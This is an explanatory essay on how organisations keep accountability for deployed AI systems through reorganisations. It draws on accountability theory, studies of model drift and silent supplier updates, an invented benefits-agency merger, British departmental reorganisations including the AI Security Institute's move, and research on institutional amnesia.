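# Keeping accountability for AI systems through repeated reorganisation

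## What accountability for an AI system consists of

An organisation that runs an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to answer for what the system does. A bank answers for the model that turns down loans, and a hospital for the software that ranks scans by urgency. Each answers for the whole deployed system, meaning the model in use on real cases, along with its instructions, data, permissions and surrounding software. Such systems can run for years, while departments merge, managers leave and whole units disappear. A reorganisation is any change in who reports to whom or which unit does what, and it can leave a system running with nobody in a position to answer for it.

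An AI system cannot answer for its own decisions. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that it has no career or professional standing to lose. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences of a bad decision. DeBardeleben partly accepts that corporate liability already covers this, as it does for autopilots and medical devices, but argues that liability must be put into practice before the system acts, through preventive controls and evidence that someone can later review. Both depend on particular people holding particular jobs, and a reorganisation changes the jobs and who holds them.

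### An actor, a forum and consequences

Writers on algorithms have largely borrowed their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who wanted to establish whether European Union institutions were accountable to anyone. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation with a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a superior, a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

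Scholars disagree about that last element. Some think explanation and debate are enough, but Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, since without it the actor is merely volunteering information. He deliberately uses "consequences" where others use "sanctions", so that the definition includes ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against public bodies and who in many countries cannot impose a penalty. When an ombudsman exposes a fault, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency.

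The definition also excludes some things that are often mistaken for accountability. Publishing a model's documentation is transparency, but it isn't accountability, because no particular body has to read the documents or ask about them. Control, the power to direct conduct in advance, is a wider notion. Accountability is retrospective. The forum asks about something that has already happened, sometimes long before, and somebody must still be able to explain it, though the organisation may have been reorganised since.

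### The problem of many hands

Even in a stable organisation, a forum may struggle to find the right person to ask. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the American political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everyone, and Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility.

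Thompson's later restatement, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), sets out the alternative. People are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The excuse that somebody else would have done the same fails, because if it cleared one person it would clear all the others too. Yet the harm a large organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. Looking for whoever designed the faulty arrangements brings back the problem of many hands, because some of the designers have gone, some people knew of the defects but lacked the power to fix them, and others had the power but did not know. Thompson's remedy is for the organisation to appoint specific overseers, independent and well informed, to watch its structure and press for changes, so that next time there is someone to hold to account.

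Staff turnover makes it harder to identify who is responsible. Newcomers conform to practices they did not start, and often leave before anyone can see whether their own ideas worked. As Bovens puts it, an organisation's conduct is often an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can avoid this problem by treating the whole organisation as the actor, as courts often do. It can then fine the organisation, but it still has no one who can explain the conduct.

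Many people contribute to a computer system, which makes it harder to hold any one of them accountable. *Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) names this problem of "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the argument for machine learning. One group frames the problem and picks the data, another trains the model, and another monitors it in use. Much of the system may also rest on a pre-trained model from a company that never foresaw this application. In the industry interviews behind *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some participants were certain that a system's provider was ultimately accountable for it, while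 others thought it was unclear who was.

### Five links

Under these accounts, five things must be in place before anyone can answer for a deployed system: a named owner, authority to change or stop the system, knowledge of its behaviour, the obligations attached to it, and a forum. Bovens's definition requires an actor, a forum and some standard to judge by. Thompson's excuses of ignorance and compulsion imply that the actor must also know how the system behaves and be able to do something about it. Any one of the five can fail while the other four appear intact.

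The accountable owner is the person who answers for the system. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, insists on a named human, arguing that if accountability belongs to a "process", nobody has enough incentive to keep checking. This argument has no trial behind it, but the failure it describes is easy to picture. A steering committee might own a model with able engineers, current documents and an attentive regulator, yet when something goes wrong, no member thinks it is their job to answer for it. A system that keeps running when nobody accepts responsibility for it is an orphaned system.

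The named owner of an AI system can lose authority over it while remaining the owner on every document. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) describes this happening between companies. A firm sells a specialist AI service, and another company's software starts calling that service and keeping the logs. The specialist firm still bears the contractual and reputational risk, but it no longer has the records and controls it would need to defend itself, though nobody has formally transferred anything. The same thing happens inside an organisation when a central platform team takes over the off switch.

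Knowledge is harder to inspect, because complete records can be mistaken for it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) warns that delivering records does not show that the recipient understands them. It proposes testing a handover (the transfer of responsibility, authority and working knowledge to a new owner) by asking the receiving group to explain the system's scope and say which questions remain open. Records also go out of date. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, retrained a fraud detector on newer data. Explanations written for the old version still had some value, but they matched the new version's decisions consistently less well than fresh ones did.

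An obligation is a duty or promise attached to the system, such as a legal requirement, a commitment to test, or an undertaking to a regulator. It is probably the easiest part of accountability to lose without noticing, since the software runs just as well without it. A competent new owner with full authority may meet every target they know about and still let an obligation lapse because they have not heard of it.

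Reports can keep going out after the forum that read them has stopped meeting. The actor still provides information, but nobody questions or judges it, so by Bovens's definition there is no longer any accountability.

### Why ownership has to continue after launch

A lapse in ownership can do harm because the data a deployed system receives changes after approval. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the usual causes in lending, fraud detection and health care: economic cycles, new rules, demographic change, and the model's own decisions, which alter the data it later receives. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tracked loans from the online lender Lending Club using the population stability index, which measures how far a distribution has shifted from its starting point. For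 the risk scores, the index rose from 0.014 in 2009 to 0.759 in 2018. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a major shift.

The effect of drift on performance varies. Ozechi trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60 per cent of a public set of transactions and ran it unchanged over four later periods. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were right, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions did somewhat better but also declined. This is a small study by a single author, and a different kind of model, trained on labelled cases, showed no significant decline over the same periods. Performance does not always decay, so someone has to keep measuring it to know whether it has.

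Suppliers also change the models that organisations use. Many organisations now rent a language model over the internet and request it by name, and the name may stay the same when the model is replaced. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, compared the public documents of nine suppliers. The name deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while ten successive releases ran under it. Outsiders could not confirm for any of the nine suppliers that the model answering requests was the one described in the published safety tests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested for changes directly by sending the same one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (the addresses at which suppliers serve models). They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them at OpenAI. Of the suppliers they asked,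 two did not reply and two would not give details, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023, with no change of version. This widely cited figure calls for more caution, because Chauvin and colleagues note that the study comparing ChatGPT over time tested openly different versions. The figure therefore shows how much a new version can disrupt software that relies on it, but tells us little about silent changes. The deployer's own procedures may miss either kind of change. Change control, the process by which an organisation approves alterations to its systems, is triggered by the organisation's own actions, and *Recursive Governance* (2026) observes that a supplier's release is not one of them. Its drastic solution is to suspend the affected AI agent until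 it has passed validation again.

Users also find new uses for a system. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) treats them as helping to shape how a language model behaves, and concludes that accountability must be continuous and shared among the supplier, the application's builder and the user. That may be right between firms, but it does not settle who inside the deploying organisation is accountable for that organisation's share. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards agency NIST that drew on three workshops and 87 papers, lists "Who Monitors?" among the open questions.

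### A merger, link by link

Reorganisations differ in cost and in which accountability links they strain. A merger tends to produce two candidates for each job and two sets of rules, and the organisation has to drop one of each. A split can give the system to one successor and the promises about it to the other. Layoffs mostly cause a loss of knowledge. Abolishing a unit may remove the system's owner and the internal forum at once, while a change of reporting line can move authority even when no one changes jobs.

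In an invented example, a benefits agency uses an AI system to flag claims that its staff should check before payment. A language model rented from a supplier reads the claimants' letters, and a scoring model ranks the claims. The head of claims checking owns the system and can switch it off within an afternoon. Under the error limit agreed by the agency's board, no more than 40 of every 100 flagged claims may turn out to be in order. After complaints about late payments, the chief executive promised the ombudsman in writing that staff would check every flagged claim within ten working days, and that the agency would report twice a year on claims it had wrongly held up.

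In April the agency merges with the employment service to form a new department. On the department's first morning, the model sorts claims as usual and the payments go out.

The head of claims checking moves to the finance division. The register of running systems and their owners still names her as the system's owner, and when someone writes to her she replies, reasonably, that it is no longer hers. In July the department appoints a successor. By then a central IT directorate holds the supplier's contract, and the new owner can stop the model only by applying to a change board that meets once a month. In May an analyst had left with a redundancy payment. The analyst knew that false flags rise every September, when student claimants change address, and used to adjust the threshold by hand, which the manual does not mention.

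Nobody repeals the error limit, but it sits in the minutes of a board that no longer exists. The new department's targets are based on money saved on wrong claims, which rewards flagging more claims. The promise to the ombudsman is in the old chief executive's correspondence. The committee that reviewed the error rate each month ended with the board, and when the October report fails to arrive, the ombudsman's office assumes the merger has delayed it.

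Over the summer the supplier replaces the language model, and employment service staff begin running their own claims through the system, which was not built for them. By November, 55% of flagged claims are in order, and some claimants have waited six weeks.

When complaints arrive, the ombudsman can still identify a responsible body, because the new department has taken on the old agency's liabilities and can apologise and pay compensation. But the old owner cannot say what happened after April, the new owner cannot say what the agency had promised, and the person who could have explained what happened in September has left. Keeping one link would not have been enough. If the monthly committee had continued, it would have seen the error rate pass 40, but without the old board's minutes it would have had no reason to think that 40 mattered.

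## What government reorganisations cost and change

The merged benefits agency is invented, but British governments often reorganise real public bodies. A British prime minister can create or abolish a department without asking Parliament. Between 1980 and 2009, prime ministers created 25 departments, 13 of which had gone by 2010. The United States created two in the same period and kept both. Auditors and researchers have measured some of the effects of British reorganisations on money, working time and staff attitudes. Their studies did not follow AI systems, but they are relevant to the people who are supposed to answer for those systems.

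### What a new department costs

The government reorganised departments and their attached public bodies more than 90 times between May 2005 and June 2009. The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010) estimated the gross cost of the 51 most significant reorganisations at £780m, or about £15m each. Finance directors of the bodies at the centre of these reorganisations reported £550m of this in a questionnaire. The accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the other £230m by filling gaps in the returns with average costs from similar reorganisations.

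The true figure is probably higher. The total leaves out 42 mostly smaller reorganisations and the slack period while a new body gets up to speed, although a third of the respondents reported a short-term fall in productivity and three-fifths a fall in morale. The auditors also listed the loss of expertise and institutional memory, which some scholars call institutional amnesia, as a cost they could not price.

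The Treasury gives no extra money for reorganisations, so bodies pay for them out of their existing budgets. Only about half of the arm's-length bodies (agencies that work at some distance from ministers) had a budget for the change when it began, and departments generally never had one. The money then comes out of routine work in unplanned ways. Checks on systems that seem to be working are part of that routine work and are easy to put off.

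The auditors found less evidence about benefits. None of the six departments that answered on this point had set any measure of what the reorganisation was meant to achieve, though nearly three-quarters of the arm's-length bodies had. One finance director told the auditors that "it was never made clear what the intended benefits were".

Anne White and Patrick Dunleavy estimated the cost of creating four government departments in *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010), published by the Institute for Government, an independent think tank in London. The government kept no systematic record of these costs, so they used annual reports, staffing statistics and interviews with officials. They concluded that a new department costs at least £15m to create.

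| Department | Time to prepare | Estimated cost | Share of running costs | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and Pensions (2001) | Local trials and detailed planning | £173m | 3% | Still running in 2026 |
| Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (2001) | Three days | £31m | 18% | Worked as one body after about two years |
| Innovation, Universities and Skills (2007) | About three days | £15m | 22% | Gone by 2009 |
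| Energy and Climate Change (2008) | One night | £16m | 20% | Merged into the business department in 2016 |

Of the four reorganisations, the most expensive has lasted and the cheapest failed within two years. Most of the cost of creating the Department for Work and Pensions, about £140m, went on bringing the pay of two workforces into line. That spending doesn't show whether the merged department could still explain what it was doing. Before the merger, officials had tested how the two sides would work together, which probably mattered more to accountability than the cost did.

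Both organisations arrived at £15m partly by coincidence. About 85 per cent of the National Audit Office's total came from arm's-length bodies. The Institute estimated the cost of whole departments with ministers to support, and its figures for some of them include lost working time.

### The arithmetic of lost working time

Staff unsettled by a reorganisation get less done. The Institute estimates this loss by assuming that a fifth of staff become a fifth less productive for ten months. The department loses 4 per cent of its staff's work over those ten months, which is equivalent to 3.3 per cent of a year's staff costs. For a department that spends £300m a year on staff, the loss is £10m.

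Newspapers and officials often repeat the larger estimate from the Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019), which puts direct costs from £15m and lost productivity at up to £34m more. Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, first presents £34m as the whole cost, but the calculation later in the article shows that it covers only lost working time. The Institute reached £34m by applying its rule for lost productivity to the staff costs of the business department formed in 2016, which implies that those costs were about £1bn a year.

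The rule is an assumption that White and Dunleavy took from the cautious end of estimates for mergers between private companies. They applied it to the environment department, which gave a loss of £10m, but did not measure anyone's output. The figures are also not fully consistent. The Institute put lost productivity at the Department for Work and Pensions at £24m, which under the rule implies staff costs of about £720m, or only about £7,000 for each of the department's more than 100,000 employees. The Institute must have counted only some of the staff or used other assumptions for that case.

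An average of 3.3 per cent also doesn't show where the loss falls. A department can absorb it if thousands of people each work a little more slowly for a while. But if one of the unsettled people leaves and nobody else understood a system, as with the analyst at the benefits agency, the department loses all of that knowledge even though its total output barely changes.

### Merging aid into the Foreign Office

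The best-documented recent case is the merger of the Foreign & Commonwealth Office with the Department for International Development, which ran most of Britain's aid programmes. The government announced the merger in June 2020 and created the new department that September. According to the National Audit Office's *Progress with the merger of FCO and DFID* (2024), the merger cost at least £24.7m over three financial years.

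This total is uncertain. The department first published a cost of £27.6m for 2021–22, and later gave the auditors a figure of £12.8m for the same year after taking out two computing programmes. It chose not to track indirect costs, such as disruption and diverted effort, because it thought this would be too complex, and it stopped tracking costs altogether in March 2023. The auditors concluded there was not enough evidence to judge whether the merger had been good value for money.

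Seven successive directors of transformation led the merger in less than three years. Each served for between two and 15 months, and three were temporary. Two higher-ranking officials and the permanent under-secretary, the department's top civil servant, provided some continuity.

Accountability for aid weakened and then partly recovered. The foreign secretary at the time wanted fully integrated teams, so the new department at first had no senior post dedicated to international development. It created one in March 2022, and a minister for development returned to the cabinet that September. The department continued to provide aid throughout this period. In July 2023, nearly three years after the merger, it appointed a second permanent under-secretary as an additional accounting officer, an official who answers for how public money is spent. The National Audit Office describes the second permanent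 under-secretary as accountable for the whole portfolio of aid programmes.

The department's plans also show which kinds of work tend to come first in a merger. In November 2021, managers sorted the 59 pieces of work in its original programme by priority. The 13 on the "must do" list included the human resources and finance system, new computers, and common terms of employment. They marked another 11 to be redesigned or removed, including work to strengthen expertise in development, a new approach to managing risk, and processes for reporting aid spending accurately.

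Some of that work continued elsewhere. A merged team built a new approach to risk, although the department's 2023 review found that its use across the organisation was mixed. But the department also rated its reduced capability in development as a "severe" risk, and in 2024 the auditors were still recommending a formal review of what it had set aside, in case it had missed something. Staff notice at once when their pay or laptops are wrong, but a gap in reporting or expertise can go unnoticed for years, and so can a lapse in the obligations attached to a deployed AI system.

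The merger also brought benefits. The auditors found a better joint response to an Ebola outbreak in Uganda, where humanitarian and political staff worked together. The new department kept, but simplified, the aid department's effective way of managing programmes.

The effect on staff is harder to judge. The department's staff engagement score in the annual civil service survey fell from 67 per cent in 2020 to 61 per cent in 2022, then recovered to 66 per cent in 2023, above the civil service median. The 2020 survey took place in October and November, after the merger, so it does not provide a pre-merger baseline. The pandemic, large cuts to the aid budget, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine also occurred during this period.

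Dunton (2025), drawing on the auditors' figures, reports that annual turnover among Grade 6 officials, who are senior managers, rose from 5.3 to 10.4 per cent between 2019–20 and 2022–23, and among the most senior civil servants from 7.6 to 11.7 per cent. People at this level often have authority over a system or remember why it works as it does. But turnover at the old aid department was already about 11 per cent before the merger, so the merger cannot explain all of the later turnover.

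### Repeated reorganisation and the fear of speaking up

Most organisations can recover from one reorganisation. A research group centred on the University of Antwerp has studied what happens when an organisation goes through another before it has fully recovered.

Their explanation is based on threat rigidity, an idea Barry Staw and two colleagues proposed in 1981. People who feel threatened tend to fall back on what they already know. Managers under threat limit decisions to a small group, impose more formal rules and rely on solutions that worked before. Staff lower down become anxious, watch their superiors for cues and avoid risks. The two reactions reinforce each other, because a small group that dislikes dissent gives staff good reason to keep quiet. These effects normally fade as people get used to the new arrangements, but frequent reorganisation leaves too little time for that.

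The group's study of sickness absence, *Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury?* (Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen, 2019), linked the absence rates of public bodies to the sequence of mergers, splits, new tasks and changes of legal status that each had been through. It covered 34 bodies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, from 2012 to 2016 (Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues, *Repetitive reform*). Absence rose disproportionately where reforms were intense and came close together. Absence can be measured without asking people how they feel, and the researchers chose it partly because it shares causes with the strain of reorganisation, such as stress and a sense of having lost control.

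Sickness absence affects accountability only indirectly, since the person who understands a system may be away when it fails. Staff keeping silent about their concerns matters more. *Just keep silent…Defensive silence as a reaction to successive structural reforms* (Wynen, Kleizen and colleagues, 2020) examines defensive silence, which means holding back a concern for fear of the consequences rather than because speaking up seems pointless.

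The researchers used surveys of Norwegian civil servants from 2006 and 2016. Two questions measured silence, with answers on a five-point scale from "very often" to "never". One asked whether, in the past year, respondents had failed to raise a matter in their own area because they assumed there would be a dispute about it. The other asked whether they had put aside proposals because of controversy about them. The researchers matched the answers to a database of 156 structural changes at the agencies concerned and found that employees of repeatedly reorganised agencies were more likely to hold back.

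To compare agencies, the researchers scored each one's history of reform in three ways. The simplest was to count every reform in the agency's lifetime. The one they thought most realistic weights each reform by one divided by the square of the years since it happened. So a reform last year counts as 1, one two years ago as 0.25, and one five years ago as 0.04. A reform in the survey year also counts as 1. An agency reorganised in each of the last three years scores 1 + 1/4 + 1/9, or about 1.36. The average agency in the 2016 survey scored 0.09 on this measure, so most had seen little recent change, and the comparison depends heavily on the minority that had.

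The two surveys drew 3,415 replies, but the researchers could use only 1,077, from 41 agencies, mainly because the others had left questions blank. *Legacies of the past* (Kleizen, 2020), the doctoral thesis that includes this study, reports that the remaining group closely resembled the full one in age, gender, length of service and position. That comparison does not cover fearfulness. People who are afraid to raise problems at work may also have skipped the survey questions about fear, in which case the study understates how much staff keep quiet about problems.

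The same research programme found that reorganisation affects how free public bodies feel to act on their own judgement. In surveys, heads of Flemish public bodies that had been through frequent and intense restructuring reported less freedom to set their own policy. In the Norwegian data, staff at repeatedly reorganised agencies gave more weight to signals from politicians. Kleizen points out that this could weaken the position of bodies meant to be independent, such as law enforcement and supervisory agencies.

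Fear of speaking up weakens oversight because a forum can question only what it hears about. Kleizen's example is the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 after a piece of foam insulation struck its wing at launch. Engineers at the US space agency NASA had long known that such strikes could be dangerous. After earlier flights survived them, managers came to regard the strikes as harmless, and engineers grew reluctant to press their concerns. The case illustrates the danger of staff staying silent, but it is not evidence that reorganisation makes them do so.

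The staff who run a deployed AI system are in a similar position. They are often the first to see that its errors are rising or that a colleague has started using it for something new. Written records may show the number of errors, but someone has to say that the number is too high. It is uncomfortable to say this to a manager who has just arrived with a savings target. If reorganisation makes staff more cautious, managers can hear less about the organisation's systems than before, even if its register is up to date and its committees are still running.

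### Whether reorganisation is the cause

Governments sometimes reorganise bodies that are already in trouble. Tony Blair's government abolished the agriculture ministry in 2001 after many critics said it had mishandled "mad cow" disease and then foot-and-mouth disease. Staff from the old ministry told White and Dunleavy's interviewees that they were exhausted and felt hated. A survey a year later would have found low morale in the newly merged department, but much of it came from the crisis that led to the merger. The creation of the Ministry of Justice in 2007 also came after a minister had let it be known that the Home Office was unmanageable.

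The Flemish absence study partly answers this objection because it follows the same bodies over several years. Such data let researchers distinguish a body that has always had high absence from one where absence rose after a reform. They can less easily separate a reform's effects from those of a decline that began just before the reform and prompted it. The Norwegian surveys are weaker on this point because each covers a single point in time. Kleizen also had no data on whether managers in the reorganised agencies had centralised decisions or added rules. Threat rigidity is therefore a plausible explanation of the pattern, but Kleizen's study did not test it.

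Who starts a reorganisation also seems to matter, and a count of reforms does not capture this. Kleizen interviewed 15 senior managers of Belgian public bodies about the history of their organisations. They were more likely to describe changes imposed from outside as frustrating, and spoke relatively well of changes they had helped to start.

Some reorganisations have also worked. Dunton reports that Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government counts survival as one sign of a good reorganisation, citing the Department for Work and Pensions and the Ministry of Justice. Dave Penman, who leads the union for senior civil servants, adds the tax authority HM Revenue & Customs, formed from two older bodies in 2005, though he notes their separate cultures were still visible almost two decades later. Survival is an imperfect test, because undoing a merger is expensive and governments may live with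 a mediocre one. The Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills is a clearer failure. Gordon Brown created it in 2007, largely to bring a colleague back into the cabinet, and recombined it with the business department in 2009, before its staff had been moved onto common pay and conditions.

The Department for Work and Pensions was planned in far more detail than most new departments. A committee of officials from the two departments and the Treasury ran local trials and prepared detailed plans for the merger. The committee recommended expanding the education department, but Blair expanded the social security department instead. Johnstone, summarising the Institute's 2019 report, says that the planning still helped to resolve many of the problems the committee had foreseen. White and Dunleavy found that most new or split departments between 1979 and 2009 had less than four days to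 prepare.

On this evidence, a hurried reorganisation has costs that nobody records, and frequent reorganisation probably makes staff more cautious and more likely to be off sick. The size of the harm depends on the state of the body beforehand, who wanted the change and how much preparation there was. Four of the studies of repeated reform come from overlapping members of one research group and use related measures, so they are not fully independent of one another.

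### The bodies that test AI models

Governments have reorganised their AI oversight bodies, as companies have reorganised their safety teams. These bodies test advanced models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. They produce evidence that a forum can use when it questions a developer or a minister, though they are not regulators.

Britain's AI Safety Institute began as a taskforce in 2023 and became an institute that November. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak's government had created in February 2023. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

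The American equivalent, the US AI Safety Institute, changed in the same year. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Both institutes kept their parent organisations in 2025, but their governments changed what the institutes were for. Such a change is easy to overlook because staff keep the same desks and managers, but it can end an undertaking just as closing the office would.

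In July 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further and abolished DSIT. Its science and innovation work moved to an enlarged business department. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds the government's shared digital services, moved to the culture department. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. A new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet gained an AI adviser and an AI Taskforce. The taskforce's job is to drive the government's overall AI strategy, and it is separate from the earlier taskforce that became the institute.

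The government gave its reasons in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. It argued that technology is the foundation of all industry and public services, not a separate sector of the economy, so technology functions belong in the departments where they can have the most direct effect. It said moving AI to the centre would reflect the urgency of spreading it through the civil service. The fact sheet covers the institute in one sentence, alongside AI strategy and adoption, and gives no separate reason for moving it.

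Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government disagreed in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She accepted that the department had struggled at first to influence the rest of government, but argued that it had come through the disruption of being set up and that the disruption would now start again. The timing supports her argument. DSIT lasted less than three and a half years, and White and Dunleavy estimated that a new department needs at least two years to settle and three or more before the expected benefits begin to appear.

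Her other objection is that responsibility is divided. The new minister for AI has duties in two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service. That service now includes the Incubator for AI, the team that builds AI tools for the civil service. The team moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT only after the 2024 election and is now in the culture department, while the Cabinet Office leads on AI adoption. If one of the team's tools goes wrong, the people who promoted it and the people who built it will answer to different ministers.

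Staff at the Institute for Government have argued both for and against putting responsibility for AI at the centre of government. Durrant, discussing the department Theresa May set up to handle Brexit, told Dunton that anything affecting the whole of government has to be run from the centre, because other departments resist instructions from an equal. AI also affects the whole of government. Dunlop, arguing the other side, notes that the Government Digital Service was in the Cabinet Office for years and still struggled to change how other departments used technology.

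The move could help or harm the AI Security Institute. Being close to the prime minister may give its warnings more weight, which would strengthen the link between knowledge and authority. It has also joined a department whose stated purpose is to speed up the use of AI, but this tension is not new, because DSIT promoted AI too. An institute that tests models is useful only if its staff report results that ministers would prefer not to hear, and the Antwerp findings suggest that repeated reorganisation makes civil servants more attentive to political signals and less willing to start an argument. However, Norwegian directorates are very different from a small team of technical specialists, who may find it easier to get other jobs and so have less to fear.

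The institute's forum has changed too. Most select committees, the groups of MPs that question ministers and officials, follow one department's work. When a department disappears, its committee loses the minister and officials it was set up to question. The fact sheet lists where each function of DSIT will go, but not which committee will ask about the institute's work.

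## How knowledge about a system is lost

A committee that questions the owner of an AI system will ask about current results, but also why the organisation chose this model and threshold, what else it tried, and which errors it already knew about. The answers are part of the organisation's institutional memory, which is what it can still recall and use about its past decisions. Engineers can often find out what a system does by testing it, but not why their predecessors built it that way.

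### What an organisation has to remember

The analyst who left the invented benefits agency in May knew that false flags rose every September. Suppose the agency had also tried a scoring model that used claimants' postcodes and dropped it because it flagged far too many people in poor districts. The new department's engineers would find a model without postcodes and might reasonably add them as an improvement. The code would contain no warning, because a rejected design usually leaves no trace in the system that replaced it.

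Organisations hold knowledge about a system in people, records and routines. *Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark, 2024) adds outsiders, who may remember what a department has forgotten. For example, an ombudsman may still have a letter from an agency that has lost its own copy.

People leave, and records can survive for years after staff stop reading them. Staff can also keep following a routine after they have forgotten the reason for it, and Stark describes agencies that do many things without knowing why. If the new department's staff had kept adjusting the threshold every September out of habit, claimants would have been safe until someone removed the step because nobody could justify it.

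Records also need people to interpret them. In *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories*, Corbett, Grube and colleagues studied four policies in three countries and carried out 40 interviews. They contrast "static" memory, which sits in one department's files, with "dynamic" memory, which people maintain by discussing the past. The two can work together, as they did in the Australian state of Victoria, where an auditor-general's report on the introduction of smart electricity meters became part of officials' account of the policy's failure and made that account more credible.

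Many AI teams write model cards, short documents that set out a model's intended use, performance and limits. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) argues that these cover too little of what happens after launch, such as when staff overruled the model and why. It proposes a record for each decision, containing the case details, the model's recommendation, the staff's decision, the outcome, the reason for any override, the versions of the model and its instructions, and the name of the accountable reviewer. The design has not been trialled in the field. Such a record might have captured the analyst's September adjustments, but it has no place for alternatives that the organisation rejected before launch, so the postcode model would still be forgotten.

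### Why institutions forget

In *Institutional Amnesia* (2000), the public management scholar Christopher Pollitt made an early case that public bodies were losing institutional memory just as computers made it easier to store information. He checked the indexes of ten well-known books in his field and found 58 entries related to change and one related to memory, continuity or precedent.

Pollitt described four ways in which an organisation loses knowledge. It may never record a decision, it may lose the record, it may keep the record where nobody can get at it quickly, or the record may be within easy reach but nobody thinks of using it. A senior European Commission official gave him an example of the last. The Commission had plenty of archived evaluations, but staff had no time to read them, and senior people moved so often that some of their successors did not know the archives existed.

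Pollitt put restructuring first among the causes of this loss. A new organisation soon loses touch with its predecessor's files and staff, and its managers feel pressure to do something new. Britain's National Health Service went through major restructuring five times between 1982 and 1998. One hospital chief executive proudly told Pollitt that she had removed all but one of the directors she inherited within 18 months.

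His other causes make the effect of restructuring worse. Each move from paper to computer, or from one kind of software to another, loses part of the record, often the part that explains who created a document and why. Fewer officials spend their whole career in public service, and management fashions encourage people to treat the past as irrelevant. At Oftel, then the British telecommunications regulator, staff turnover was so high that outside consultants were sometimes the best substitute for an institutional memory. An organisation that relies on a supplier's engineers to explain its AI system is in much the same position, and it loses their knowledge when the contract ends.

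Pollitt supported his argument with examples but acknowledged that nobody had measured how common the problem was. Stark later collected more systematic evidence, summarised in *Why government agencies forget* (2019), a research brief from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG). He followed what governments did with the lessons of four public inquiries, into floods in England, an earthquake in New Zealand, bushfires in Australia and the SARS outbreak in Canada. He also drew on 100 interviews with ministers, officials and other public sector leaders, and identified four causes of amnesia.

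Interviewees most often attributed the loss of knowledge to churn, the constant movement of staff and restructuring of agencies. Central agencies lost knowledge fastest, because ambitious officials passed through them quickly on the way to promotion. Departments responsible for one policy area lost it a little more slowly, partly because interest groups kept reminding them. Expert agencies kept it best, because specialists stayed longer and saw preserving it as part of their job. With the move of Britain's AI Security Institute into the Cabinet Office, a central agency, how well the institute keeps its knowledge probably depends on whether its staff continue to work like specialists or begin to change jobs as often as their new colleagues.

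Another cause was weak absorptive capacity, meaning an organisation's limited ability to build changes into its existing rules and procedures. Lessons about floods, fires and earthquakes had to fit into complicated planning law, where new measures could easily get lost. Independent oversight helped. After the Australian bushfires, an official monitor kept checking whether the government had carried out its commitments.

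Some forgetting was strategic, because it suited politicians or officials to let a matter drop. The remaining cause was a lack of storytelling. Interviewees repeatedly stressed the importance of people who knew the story of a crisis and passed on the reasons for what followed. The Antwerp findings on defensive silence suggest that staff who have learned to avoid arguments may also avoid telling a new manager why an old decision was right.

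The interviews show what experienced people believed was happening, but not how much each cause contributed. The cases were also unusually memorable, since each involved a disaster, a public inquiry and a published report. The only record of how a scoring model's threshold was chosen may be an email, so organisations probably forget such decisions faster.

In *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government*, Stark, Gajurel and colleagues (2026) compare the public services of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and conclude that these bureaucracies cannot always recall or use what they once knew. They attribute much of the loss to culture, relationships and the way officials make sense of their work, so better filing alone would not fix it.

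### When forgetting helps

Stark does not think organisations should try to remember everything. In his 2024 article he argues that people free of old habits innovate more easily, and that staff who move around spread knowledge across the public service. He cites a 1984 theory that performance improves as turnover rises from low to moderate levels, and gets worse once turnover is high. A new start can also help an organisation put a painful failure behind it.

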